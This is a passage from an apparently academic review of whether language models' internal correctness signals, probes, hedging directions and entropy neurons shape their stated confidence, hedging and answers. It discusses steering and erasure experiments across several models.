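Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that output confidence could predict, and tested the remainder. For ratings on the ten-class scale, the remainder still predicted withdrawal in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64), but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. In the reverse analysis, the remainder of output confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and withdrawal (0.63). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, its remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. Kumaran concludes that stated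 confidence also reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

This argument has a gap, because a noisy estimate of correctness could produce the same result. If the model withdraws an answer whenever its stated confidence is too low, noise that lowers the confidence also causes withdrawals. The remainder would then predict withdrawal without predicting correctness, as Kumaran found. The model rated and withdrew answers in separate runs, so the noise would have to persist across runs, as a systematic error would. For example, a model that overrates any answer naming a famous person would give such answers high confidence in one run and keep them in the other. Its rating would still be an estimate of correctness, though a poor one.

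Probes add some support for Kumaran's reading. In Gemma 4, at the token after the answer and before any mention of withdrawing it, probes predicted the later decision on whether to withdraw it with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. So most of this information arises after the model has processed the options and its own answer. The correctness probe also did no better than a classifier given only stated and output confidence. These results give little sign that Gemma has information about its errors that it doesn't express.

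In this study, the direction that shifted Gemma 4's abstentions was perpendicular to the output-confidence direction, so a signal other than output confidence can affect whether the model abstains. But this result fits both readings, since lowering a mistaken estimate of correctness would also make a model abstain more often.

To tell the two readings apart, an experimenter could change the stakes while keeping the question and answer the same. A warning before the answer that mistakes will have serious consequences should make the model less ready to commit, but it shouldn't change an estimate of whether "Canberra" is right. If the warning shifted the hidden state after the answer along the stated-confidence direction, that would favour the readiness reading. The experimenter could also keep the stakes the same and add a reliable passage that confirms or contradicts the answer. The signal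 should change under both readings, but a signal of correctness should track the evidence even when the model can't decline to answer.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) replaced wrong answers by two 3-billion-parameter models with the right ones, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asked the models to rate the new answers. The models' confidence rose for some questions but fell sharply for others. A signal that reliably tracked correctness wouldn't fall when a right answer replaced a wrong one. But the models may not have known the right answers, in which case their confidence could fall even if it reflected what they knew.

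### Hedging in free text

In ordinary use, models seldom give a numerical rating, so users have to judge their confidence from phrases like "maybe". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls such hedging. They sampled several answers to each question and had a language model score how much doubt each answer expressed, so that "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". They then took the hidden state at the last token of each question, subtracted the average for the questions with the least doubtful answers from the average for those with the most doubtful answers, and scaled the result to length 1.

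In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, adding this hedging direction at every token made answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction derived from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. Qwen responded much less than the other models. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, since the doubtful and confident groups lie further apart in Qwen's hidden states and a vector of the same length covers less of the distance between them.

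The direction may partly represent abstention. "I don't know" counts as highly uncertain in the doubt scores, and Ji and colleagues note that the models' original answers rarely hedged without declining to answer. However, they derived the direction using a prompt that encourages doubt, which probably produced more hedged answers.

They compared this expressed doubt with the model's uncertainty about what to say, which they measured by semantic entropy. This involves sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing

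H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If a model names Almaty as Kazakhstan's capital in five samples and Astana in five, H is one bit. If it says Almaty every time, H is zero, although the answer is wrong. Semantic entropy therefore measures how consistent the model is, which is related to correctness but not the same.

The table gives the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy, with the percentage of questions the model declined in brackets.

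| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5.4) | 0.38 (9.1) | 0.05 (42.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (1.9) | 0.24 (6.1) | 0.15 (15.4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 (3.5) | 0.31 (8.0) | 0.08 (37.1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 (0.9) | 0.49 (3.5) | 0.59 (14.0) |

The near-zero correlations on PopQA exaggerate the mismatch. As Ji and colleagues acknowledge, a model that replies "I don't know" in every sample expresses great doubt but has a semantic entropy of zero. Two of the models declined to answer more than a third of these questions. Where the models seldom declined, the correlations were mostly moderate. The models hedge somewhat more when their answers vary, but they also give many inconsistent answers without any sign of doubt.

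Ji and colleagues then tied the model's hedging to its semantic entropy. When a detector predicted a wrong answer, they pushed the model along the hedging direction by an amount that depended on how far its semantic entropy exceeded its expressed doubt, with both on a common scale. For Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Open, the share of questions with confident wrong answers fell from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent. Added hedges on wrong answers accounted for 6.5 of those 14 points, and an increase in refusals accounted for the other 7.5. Random vectors applied in the same way lowered the share to 35.2 per cent. On TriviaQA, the hedging direction had little advantage, lowering the share from 23.3 to 19.0 per cent, while random vectors lowered it to 20.1 per cent.

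This is useful engineering, and it shows that the model can express more doubt than it normally does. But the experimenters measured the uncertainty and chose the strength of the intervention themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the model's own hedging depends on its uncertainty or on something correlated with it, such as how obscure the question is.

### Erasing correctness and measuring hedging

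A direct test would erase a correctness signal and check whether the model still hedged more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. No study appears to have done this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did the erasure but not the check on hedging. It used RLACE, an adversarial erasure method, to remove a correctness direction from the hidden states of five models, which lowered the AUROC of correctness probes from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. The paper calls the erased subspace necessary for detecting correctness, but the detector was a probe, so the results don't show whether the models would have hedged differently.

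*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) removes a model's means of expressing doubt instead of the information behind it. Switching off the 20 internal features most specific to prompts about possibility made the model replace expressions of uncertainty with plain "is" or "did" on all 206 prompts where it had originally responded correctly. Switching off random features had no effect, and partly suppressing the 20 features had a graded effect. This shows that the model needs those features to hedge, but it doesn't show what normally activates them.

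Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ratings. They found ten attention heads and MLPs that raised stated confidence when the model was wrong, and replaced their activations with averages. On PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.570 to 0.018. However, a model can have zero calibration error if it rates every answer at its overall accuracy. The AUROC of the ratings would show whether they had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

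These edits would make good positive controls for the missing experiment. Based on the swap results, an experimenter could erase correctness from Gemma's answer tokens and the newline at layers 21 to 26, then measure how far the ratings' AUROC falls from 0.71. Erasing stated confidence at the same places would show how large an effect to expect if the ratings depended on the erased signal.

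## Whether the correctness signal shapes the answers themselves

A hedge or a confidence rating accompanies an answer that the model has already chosen. Testing whether a correctness signal affects that choice is much harder, because detecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. A model that detects that "Almaty" is wrong for the capital of Kazakhstan still has to find "Astana". Its accuracy might therefore not improve even if it made full use of the signal.

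### When switching answers pays

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and a perfect signal marks the 40 wrong answers. On those 40 questions, the model could rule out its first choice, guess among the other three options, and get about 13 more right. If the questions were yes-no, the model could get all of them right by switching the marked answers. On an open-ended question, ruling out one answer helps only if the model's next candidate is right.

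Real signals are less reliable. Suppose the signal flags 70 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones, which is 28 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Switching on all of them gains about 9 right answers and loses 12, so accuracy falls from 60 per cent to about 57. Switching pays only if

P(next candidate is right | flagged) > P(first choice is right | flagged)

In this example the first probability is 23 per cent and the second is 30 per cent. Yet the flag has an AUROC of 0.75, about as high as that of some probes that predict correctness before a model answers. It would be a good guide to hedging, since the model is right on 30 per cent of the flagged questions and 80 per cent of the others. The same signal can therefore improve a model's hedging while making its answers worse.

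A correctness signal could still affect answers in other ways, such as by making a model that reasons in writing go back and try something else, or by lowering the probability of the most likely answer without putting another ahead of it. A tester should therefore record output confidence and any corrections the model makes, as well as accuracy.

A fall in accuracy after erasure would be ambiguous too. A probe that predicts, before the model answers, whether it will be right may simply detect how strongly the model has recalled the relevant fact. Erasing that signal could weaken the recall, and the model would then answer worse even if it never assessed its chance of being right. To check for this, the tester can train a second probe to predict which answer the model will give, and see whether it works as well after the erasure as before.

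### A small model that searches for its answers

A correctness signal would be useful to a model that can backtrack. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve a puzzle by combining some of six given numbers to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. If the model multiplies 6 by 75, no further moves reach 425, so it has to write a BACK step, which restores an earlier state. Multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle.

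The puzzle let the researchers label every intermediate state exactly by whether the target was still reachable without going back. They also labelled each trace (the model's full written search) by whether its final expression was right, which it was for 71 per cent of the test puzzles. Linear probes predicted this outcome better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The final figure is less impressive because by then the model has written out its search, so the hidden states can reflect whether it found a solution, and the signal has little of the answer left to influence.

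Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the answers by steering. They used the probes' weights, the difference between the mean hidden states for right and wrong traces, and a vector v that they optimised directly to make the right expression more likely:

v = the vector that minimises the average of −log p(right expression | trace so far, h + v)

The model solved each test puzzle once with steering and once without. The table gives results for steering attention heads, with the best settings for the mean difference and the optimised vector.

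| Direction | Puzzles improved, of 256 | Puzzles worsened, of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

At 71 per cent accuracy, the model gets about 74 of 256 puzzles wrong, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Steering with the mean difference gave a net gain of one puzzle, or 0.4 percentage points. The rough 95 per cent interval runs from −1.9 to 2.7, which rules out a large benefit in this setting. Other components, positions and strengths gave no consistent benefit either, over 236 settings in all. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

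Some of these attempts had weaknesses in their design. The researchers tested each steering strength on only 16 validation puzzles, too few to identify the best one reliably. They also optimised v on traces that the model had already written. If the model had searched in the wrong place, v had to make it write an expression that the search didn't support, which is a different task from making it search better.

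A more basic problem is that steering adds the same vector on every puzzle, while the right next move differs from one puzzle to another. The vector can change only general habits, such as how readily the model backtracks, and can't specify a particular step, such as multiplying 10 by 50. Steering did affect the model's output, changing how long the traces were, how often the model wrote BACK and whether its final expression was well formed. Nwadike and colleagues also cite earlier studies that improved accuracy by steering such habits, including how often a model reflects or changes its approach.

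Steering failed to improve the answers, but this doesn't rule out that the model uses the signal, because the researchers never removed it. If the model uses reachability to decide when to backtrack, a push towards "reachable" would make it backtrack less often from every state. It would then avoid some needless detours but get stuck in more dead ends. This would fit the observed results, in which some puzzles improved and others worsened.

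A removal test would suit this model well. The experimenter could erase reachability from the hidden states after each move and count how often the model writes BACK from dead ends and from states that can still reach the target. If the model uses the signal, the difference between those rates should shrink more than it does after matched random removals. This test doesn't require the model to solve more puzzles, and the exact labels would make the result easy to interpret.

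### Steering on common misconceptions

Steering had a clearer effect in some larger models. *The Confidence Manifold* studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The researchers attached a right or a wrong answer to each question and recorded the hidden state at the last token. In every model, a probe limited to the dimensions that varied most closely with correctness reached its highest AUROC with two to eight dimensions. For the smallest GPT-2, AUROC was 0.758 with three dimensions and 0.621 with 32.

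The researchers argue that the decline is evidence of a low-dimensional signal, because extra dimensions would do no harm if correctness were spread across many directions. But extra dimensions also let a probe overfit the training questions, which can lower its AUROC on new questions even if those dimensions carry some of the signal. The range of two to eight is therefore better read as the number of dimensions a probe can exploit with this much data. In Qwen2-7B, a probe still reached 0.75 after 32 rounds of INLP. This is hard to reconcile with a signal confined to eight dimensions, although INLP often removes inefficient directions.

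For the steering test, the models wrote their own answers to 617 questions that the researchers had not used to fit the correctness direction. The researchers added this direction at every token in one layer. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent with the strongest push towards wrong answers and 52 per cent with the strongest push towards right ones. The paper reports a 9.1-point shift in the hallucination rate, which is the difference between the two steered rates before rounding. Steering towards right answers lowered the error rate by only about 4 points compared with no steering.

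The table gives the same difference for all six models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean fewer errors at the positive extreme.

| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Random direction perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
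| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

If we treat the two extremes as independent samples of 617 questions, each difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The three largest effects are then unlikely to be chance, but the other three could be. The paper also subtracts the effect of the control, a random perpendicular direction, from that of the correctness direction, which gives 7.3 points for Gemma. Most of that comes from the control, which had a negative effect larger in size than the correctness direction's. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so a negative control effect shouldn't count in favour of the correctness direction.

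The measure of error is also crude. The researchers counted an answer as right if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's list of right answers than with its list of wrong ones. This method agreed poorly with a language model judge on 300 generated answers. A push that made a model's wording more like that of the right answers could lower the measured error rate even if the model asserted just as many falsehoods.

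The direction may partly encode such features of TruthfulQA. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. The researchers ruled out answer length as an explanation. Their probe also worked on reworded answers, but the rewording only added phrases like "Simply put" before the original answer, so this test can't rule out subtler differences in style.

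The direction is also less informative about answers that the model writes itself. On a multiple-choice test with Qwen2-7B, the detector distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.957 when the answers were supplied, but only 0.688 when the model generated them. The lower figure is the relevant one here, because a signal can shape an answer only if it is present while the model is producing that answer.

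Some evidence also suggests that Qwen2-7B doesn't rely on the signal when it judges answers to TruthfulQA questions. The researchers asked the model whether an answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". On three ordinary question sets, this probability had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, close to that of the signal decoded from the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.48, about chance, while the decoded signal's was 0.93. If the signal had strongly influenced the model's verdicts, they should have been better than chance. The signal might still have had some influence that the appeal of the misconceptions outweighed.

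In the paper's erasure test, probe accuracy fell to chance, which confirms that the researchers removed the correctness signal. But they never tested the models' answers with the signal removed, so the test doesn't show whether it shapes those answers.

The claim that correctness has at most five "causal" dimensions has the same weakness. The researchers used DAS to find dimensions that flip a classifier's prediction when swapped between right and wrong examples. They worked from stored hidden states and did not load the language model. A single dimension also came within 0.011 AUROC of the best result in every model, so even for the classifier there is little evidence for more than one. To test whether the direction affects the language model's answers, as "causal" implies, researchers could erase it while Qwen2-7B answers the 617 questions and check whether the model repeats more misconceptions.

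### Removing a probe's direction from a misled model

One study did let a model answer after removing a probe's direction. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, which was trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. They inserted a falsehood about each of 25 facts into prompts in five ways. When a prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, such as "How many inhabitants does London, the capital of France, have?", the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got between one and four of the facts wrong. The wording thus strongly affected whether Minerva applied what it knew, much as the hints about unanswerable questions changed whether models declined.

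The model made 29 errors. To see whether it still represented the right word, Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state would lead the model to say. In 25 of the 29 cases, the right word was among the lens's top ten in at least one of layers 19 to 29. For these 25 prompts, they removed one direction at every token in those layers and had the model answer again.

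| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Answers changed at all, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The false word, such as "London" | 11 | 22 |
| A probe for false premises | 0 | 3 |
| The right word, such as "Paris" | 0 | 12 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |

Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. The probe came from 640 prompts about other facts, in pairs that differed only in whether the premise was true. Davide and Collovà conclude that a direction can be decodable without causally controlling what the model writes.

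The difference between 11 and 0 is unlikely to be chance, but one would expect a score of 0 even if the model used the probe's signal. The probe detects that a premise is false. If Minerva relied on this signal to object to falsehoods, removing it would make the model object less. The model had already failed to object on all 25 prompts, so removing the signal could not reduce its objections.

The informative prompts are the 96 on which Minerva gave the truth. If removing the probe's direction made the model accept more falsehoods on these prompts, and removing random directions did not, that would be evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. The researchers had already removed the right word's direction from these 96 prompts and from 20 prompts with true premises, and the right word disappeared from 99 of the 116 answers. This would show that the test can detect a change, although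 removing a word's direction is a blunter intervention than removing a judgement about the premise.

They also removed the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61 per cent, compared with 77 per cent at layer 10 and 50 per cent for chance. If the model uses the information near layer 10, an edit at layer 19 comes too late. And as the two-dimensional example showed, projecting out a probe's weights can leave much of the signal in other directions.

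When the researchers made "London" hard to say, Minerva often gave the right name instead, as in the 11 corrections. Knowing that its first choice was wrong would help the model on these questions, but the researchers supplied that knowledge themselves by choosing which word to suppress. Suppressing the false word with a direction taken straight from the model's output matrix worked about as well, with 12 apparent corrections against 13 by an automatic count. The corrections therefore show that Minerva could recover the right word, but not whether any internal sign of error normally helps it do so.

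### Answers that form in order of confidence

Output confidence directly affects how diffusion language models produce an answer. These models start with every position in the answer hidden and fill the positions in over several steps, beginning with those where the most likely token has the highest probability. Each revealed token influences the rest. Anything that shifts these probabilities could therefore change the order in which the model fills in the positions, and so change the answer.

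But these probabilities may contain little information about correctness. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, gave LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model, school mathematics problems with some letters swapped. The next table compares its answers to 400 problems with and without the swaps.

| Measure | Clean text | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Average output confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
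| AUROC of output confidence for correctness | 0.666 | 0.575 |

When the problems were garbled, the model got far more of them wrong but was almost as confident as before. A linear probe on the hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens, predicted correctness on the garbled problems with an AUROC of 0.665, about as well as output confidence did on clean text. The probe's advantage over output confidence varied between experiments. It averaged 0.073 over four sets of random typing errors, and in one set the probe did worse.

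Yadav and colleagues describe what the probe detects as information the model held but failed to report. But the probe reads the hidden states of the answer's tokens, so some of that information may arise only as the model generates the answer. In a separate comparison, a probe limited to the prompt's tokens reached 0.647, against 0.720 when the answer's tokens were included. The prompt-only result doesn't establish that the information preceded the answer, because LLaDA's attention is bidirectional and the prompt's hidden states can reflect the answer.

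The researchers also tried to make the model act on a related signal. A probe could tell garbled text from clean text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. They used the probe in training to lower the model's confidence wherever it detected errors, and during generation to delay committing to tokens at those positions. With either method, output confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than it did after simply training the model to match its own predictions on clean text.

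Their explanation is that the detector's score depends on the question and is nearly the same whichever answer the model gives, so it can't favour one answer over another. This applies to any correctness signal that mostly reflects how hard a question is. A model could use such a signal to decide when to hedge, but not to choose between "Astana" and "Almaty". The explanation is less convincing for the failure they measured, because AUROC compares answers to different questions, and a score that separates hard questions from easy ones can raise AUROC.

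Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, made LLaDA less confident without improving the ranking. It lowered the calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133 and left the AUROC at 0.575. Some language models contain neurons with a similar effect.

### Neurons that change confidence but not the likeliest answer

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues described these neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They called them entropy neurons because the neurons control how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

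An entropy neuron works through the last step before the output. The model divides its final hidden state h by a measure of its size, s(h), and multiplies the result by the output matrix U to get the logits. The neuron adds a vector n to h, with some strength a. What makes it unusual is that n lies almost entirely in directions that U ignores, so Un is close to zero. Leaving out some details of the normalisation,

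logits = U(h + an) / s(h + an) ≈ Uh / s(h + an)

The neuron hardly changes the top of the fraction, but it makes the bottom larger. All the logits shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same. Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the neuron doubles the size of the hidden state:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
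| Neuron active | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 bits |

A model that always picks the likeliest token gives the same answer in both cases. But if it samples from the probabilities, it picks another token 33 per cent of the time rather than 13 per cent. So a change in confidence alone can change the answers that users see.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by ablating the neurons (replacing their activations with their averages), once normally and once with the size measure s held at its original value. Most of an entropy neuron's effect on the model's output disappeared when s was held fixed, so the neuron acts mainly by rescaling the logits, as the formula predicts. Models become very confident about the next token in text that repeats an earlier passage. Some of these neurons held that confidence down, and ablating them raised it.

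The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. Moving towards these frequencies makes a model favour common words when it has little other information. Unlike a uniform rescaling, this can change which token is most likely.

The evidence for these neurons is stronger than the evidence for decoded correctness signals, because the researchers identified both what the neurons change and how. But that evidence is about output confidence, which a model can lower for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is right. The experiments don't show whether correctness signals like those that probes detect help activate the neurons.

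An experimenter could test this directly by erasing the correctness signal from the hidden states in the middle layers, letting the model answer, and measuring whether the entropy neurons still respond differently to questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. Ablating the neurons would serve as a positive control for changes in output confidence. If erasing the signal removed the difference in the neurons' responses and lowered the AUROC of output confidence, but the model kept giving the same answers, then the signal would be affecting the model's confidence in its answers but not the answers themselves.
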